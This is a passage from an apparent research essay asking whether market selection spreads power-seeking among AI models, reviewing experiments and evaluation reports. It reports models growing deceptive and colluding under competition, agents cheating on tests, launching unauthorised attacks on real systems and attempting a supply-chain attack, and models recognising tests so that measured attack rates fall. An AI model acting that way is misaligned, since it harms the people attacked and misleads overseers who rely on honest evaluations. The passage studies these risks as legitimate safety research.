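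This experiment answers all five questions, but for accuracy and brevity rather than power-seeking. It shows that harsh enough competition can overcome chance within 25 rounds, even among only 20 agents. It also shows why premise 3 can fail, since selection for brevity also produced inaccuracy. The main unrealistic feature is that customers kept paying 100 units for every answer when nine in ten were wrong. Real customers would have left, which is the response premise 5 is about.

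### Training or prompting one model

Other experiments have found that competition makes language models behave worse, but most of them changed one model instead of selecting among many. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write two versions of a sales pitch, campaign message or social media post. Twenty simulated people said which version they preferred, and El and Zou fine-tuned each model on its winning version. In one method, they also trained the models to predict what the audience thought.

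Both models generally became more persuasive. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. In the most striking case, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, but only from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. When El and Zou described the simulated people by demographics instead of biographies, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

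Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. That makes the simulated audience a more credible stand-in for real people, but it doesn't show why misleading claims increased.

El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones. They didn't train a control model on a randomly chosen version from each pair, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of fine-tuning a model on its own writing. For example, after the simpler kind of training, the share of Qwen's sales pitches with misleading claims rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, or from about 9 to 15 pitches in 1,024. Yet the model's win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point, a smaller gain than one would expect if misleading claims had spread because they won customers. A more direct test would count the pairs in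 which the audience chose the more misleading pitch.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, kept their models' weights fixed after training and let experience accumulate in the prompt. Their agents could solve a mathematics problem directly, which deducted 0.2 units, or use a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained with rewards for tool use, used the tool on 57 per cent of hard problems. After it had worked through five easy problems, where the tool seldom helped enough to justify the larger deduction, it used the tool on 17 per cent of hard problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

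The agent's average profit on a hard problem, calculated from the prices and figures above, fell from about 2.5 units to about 2.0, so the new habit was bad for the agent as well as for its user. Han and colleagues describe this kind of change as a shift towards self-interested behaviour, but it looks more like the model applied a lesson from easy problems too widely. The main experiments also lacked a control with random rewards, which would show whether the agent was responding to its earnings or merely repeating what it had done before.

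Their imitation experiment is closer to evolution because behaviour could spread between agents. In each of three rounds, eight agents decided whether to collude, then saw what everyone had done and earned. Collusion spread when it needed only two or four colluders to succeed, but when it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and it often nearly vanished. The agents' training against collusion lowered the starting rate but didn't prevent the spread. Still, no agent went out of business and no successful agent was duplicated, so this was learning within a fixed group.

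*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In its experiment, agents bid for contracts from a simulated client that couldn't check what they said about themselves. After one session, an agent reflected on the session and rewrote its own instructions once. A Qwen model that was allowed to deceive raised its win rate from 12 to 56 per cent, and its bids became more deceptive.

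But deception was already common before any rewriting. Even without permission to deceive, every model had made at least one false claim in 84 per cent or more of its single-round bids. The biggest change was in how well the deceptive bids worked. One rewrite by one agent also doesn't show evolutionary stability. Orzack and Sober define a strategy as evolutionarily stable if no alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. Testing that would mean putting a few honest bidders among many deceptive ones, copying the winners, and seeing whether honesty spread. Ying and colleagues included a "neutral" condition, but its agents reflected without guidance on how to win, so it was not a random-selection control.

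These experiments show that feedback from competition can make a model less honest even when no one asks it to be. This supports premise 4, since it gives selection something to act on. The experiments don't show whether dishonest variants would then displace honest ones.

### Family trees of real models

Outside the laboratory, the best records of inheritance among AI models come from Hugging Face. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and built family trees from the links between fine-tuned models and their parents. They measured similarity between models mainly by comparing metadata, such as licence, languages and intended task.

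Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. But siblings were usually more similar to each other than to their parent. Random mutation would produce the reverse, because a child differs from its parent by one set of mutations and from its sibling by two. Siblings can be closer only if they tend to change in the same direction.

Licences differed in about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, and 84 per cent of those changes followed a single ordering, broadly from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Laufer and colleagues call this "drift", but biologists use that word for random change, which is nearly the opposite. They suggest that the pattern reflects pressure from markets or developers' habits.

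A shift toward permissive licences between parent and child models is evidence of directed change, but it does not by itself show selection. In Price's equation, a change between parent and child belongs in the transmission term, which is separate from the selection term. If developers prefer permissive licences and relabel the models they modify, such licences will become common even if the models that carry them have no more descendants than others.

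The family trees could also reveal selection, because they record how many descendants each model has. These numbers vary widely. For example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own. Researchers could test many models for power-seeking, check whether children resemble their parents in this respect, and then see whether the more power-seeking models had more descendants than others of similar size, age and ability. Metadata can't replace these tests, because a model with the same licence as its parent may behave differently.

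Such a study would have to be large. Suppose power-seeking gave models 10 per cent more descendants on average, and the standard deviation in the number of descendants was three times the mean. By the usual sample-size formula, researchers would need about 14,000 unrelated models with the trait and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Hugging Face might supply that many, but there are too few frontier developers ever to do so. Counting the descendants of frontier models therefore couldn't distinguish even a real advantage of this size from luck.

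### Cheating and the recognition of tests

If AI models differ in how often they cheat on tasks, selection could act on that difference. But a comparison of current models can't show whether cheating is becoming more common, whether a model's successors inherit its rate of cheating, or whether customers prefer models that cheat more. Buyers who saw the results might choose the model that cheats least.

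*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the cheating included attacks on unrelated computer systems. Such an attack counts as power-seeking when it gives an agent access that nobody meant it to have. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that training methods were responsible.

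This is evidence against the version of the selection argument in which power-seeking spreads as a by-product of capability. It isn't decisive, because developers were also trying to reduce such behaviour. In the earlier breeder's equation example, strong enough selection against power-seeking held it steady even though it was correlated with capability. A flat trend could therefore mean that the two traits are unrelated, or that developers' efforts are offsetting the increase in power-seeking that selection for capability would otherwise cause.

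Behavioural tests are also harder to interpret when models can recognise them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking skills in July 2026, in which the institute gave agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Some of the agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). If a later model attacked less often in the same scenario, it might be less inclined to attack or only better at recognising tests.

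A new model could attack less often in tests only because it recognises more of them. Suppose an old model recognises the test in 10 runs out of 100 and never attacks in those, but attacks in 18 of the other 90. A new model recognises it in 60 runs out of 100, never attacks in those, and attacks in 8 of the other 40. Both models attack in 20 per cent of the runs in which they don't recognise the test, but the overall attack rate falls from 18 per cent to 8, as if selection had made the model more docile.

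A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so comparing those runs is not enough. Researchers could also make the scenario more realistic, or suppress the internal features that represent being tested, and see whether attacks return. If attacks return, developers who choose models by their test results may be repeating Ofria's mistake. Otherwise, the new model is probably tamer, and Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding looks more apt.

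### What would count for and against the argument

An adapted version of Pilgrim's market could test the selection argument itself. The agents would do longer tasks and could take more computing time or access than their users intended. Only some would start with a tendency to do so, but all would be equally capable. Customers could notice misconduct and leave, and a developer could retrain or withdraw an agent. As a control, a matching set of runs would copy agents at random.

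The argument would gain support if power-seeking agents repeatedly became more common in the market runs than in the random runs. With ten matched pairs of runs, there is only a 1 in 1,024 probability that the market run would have more power-seeking agents in every pair by chance. The same pattern among real models would be stronger evidence, with power-seeking in one generation predicting wider use and more descendants in the next.

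The argument would be weaker if power-seeking agents did no better than in the random runs, in an experiment large enough to detect a modest advantage. Evidence that retraining removes power-seeking faster than competition spreads it would also weaken the argument, provided the models could not recognise the tests.

If power-seeking spread only when customers and developers never checked for it, that would fit Boudry and Friederich's view that selfishness evolves once control lapses. If it spread among agents of mixed ability but not among equally capable ones, it would be a by-product of capability, and developers would need to break the link between capability and power-seeking instead of changing what the market rewards.
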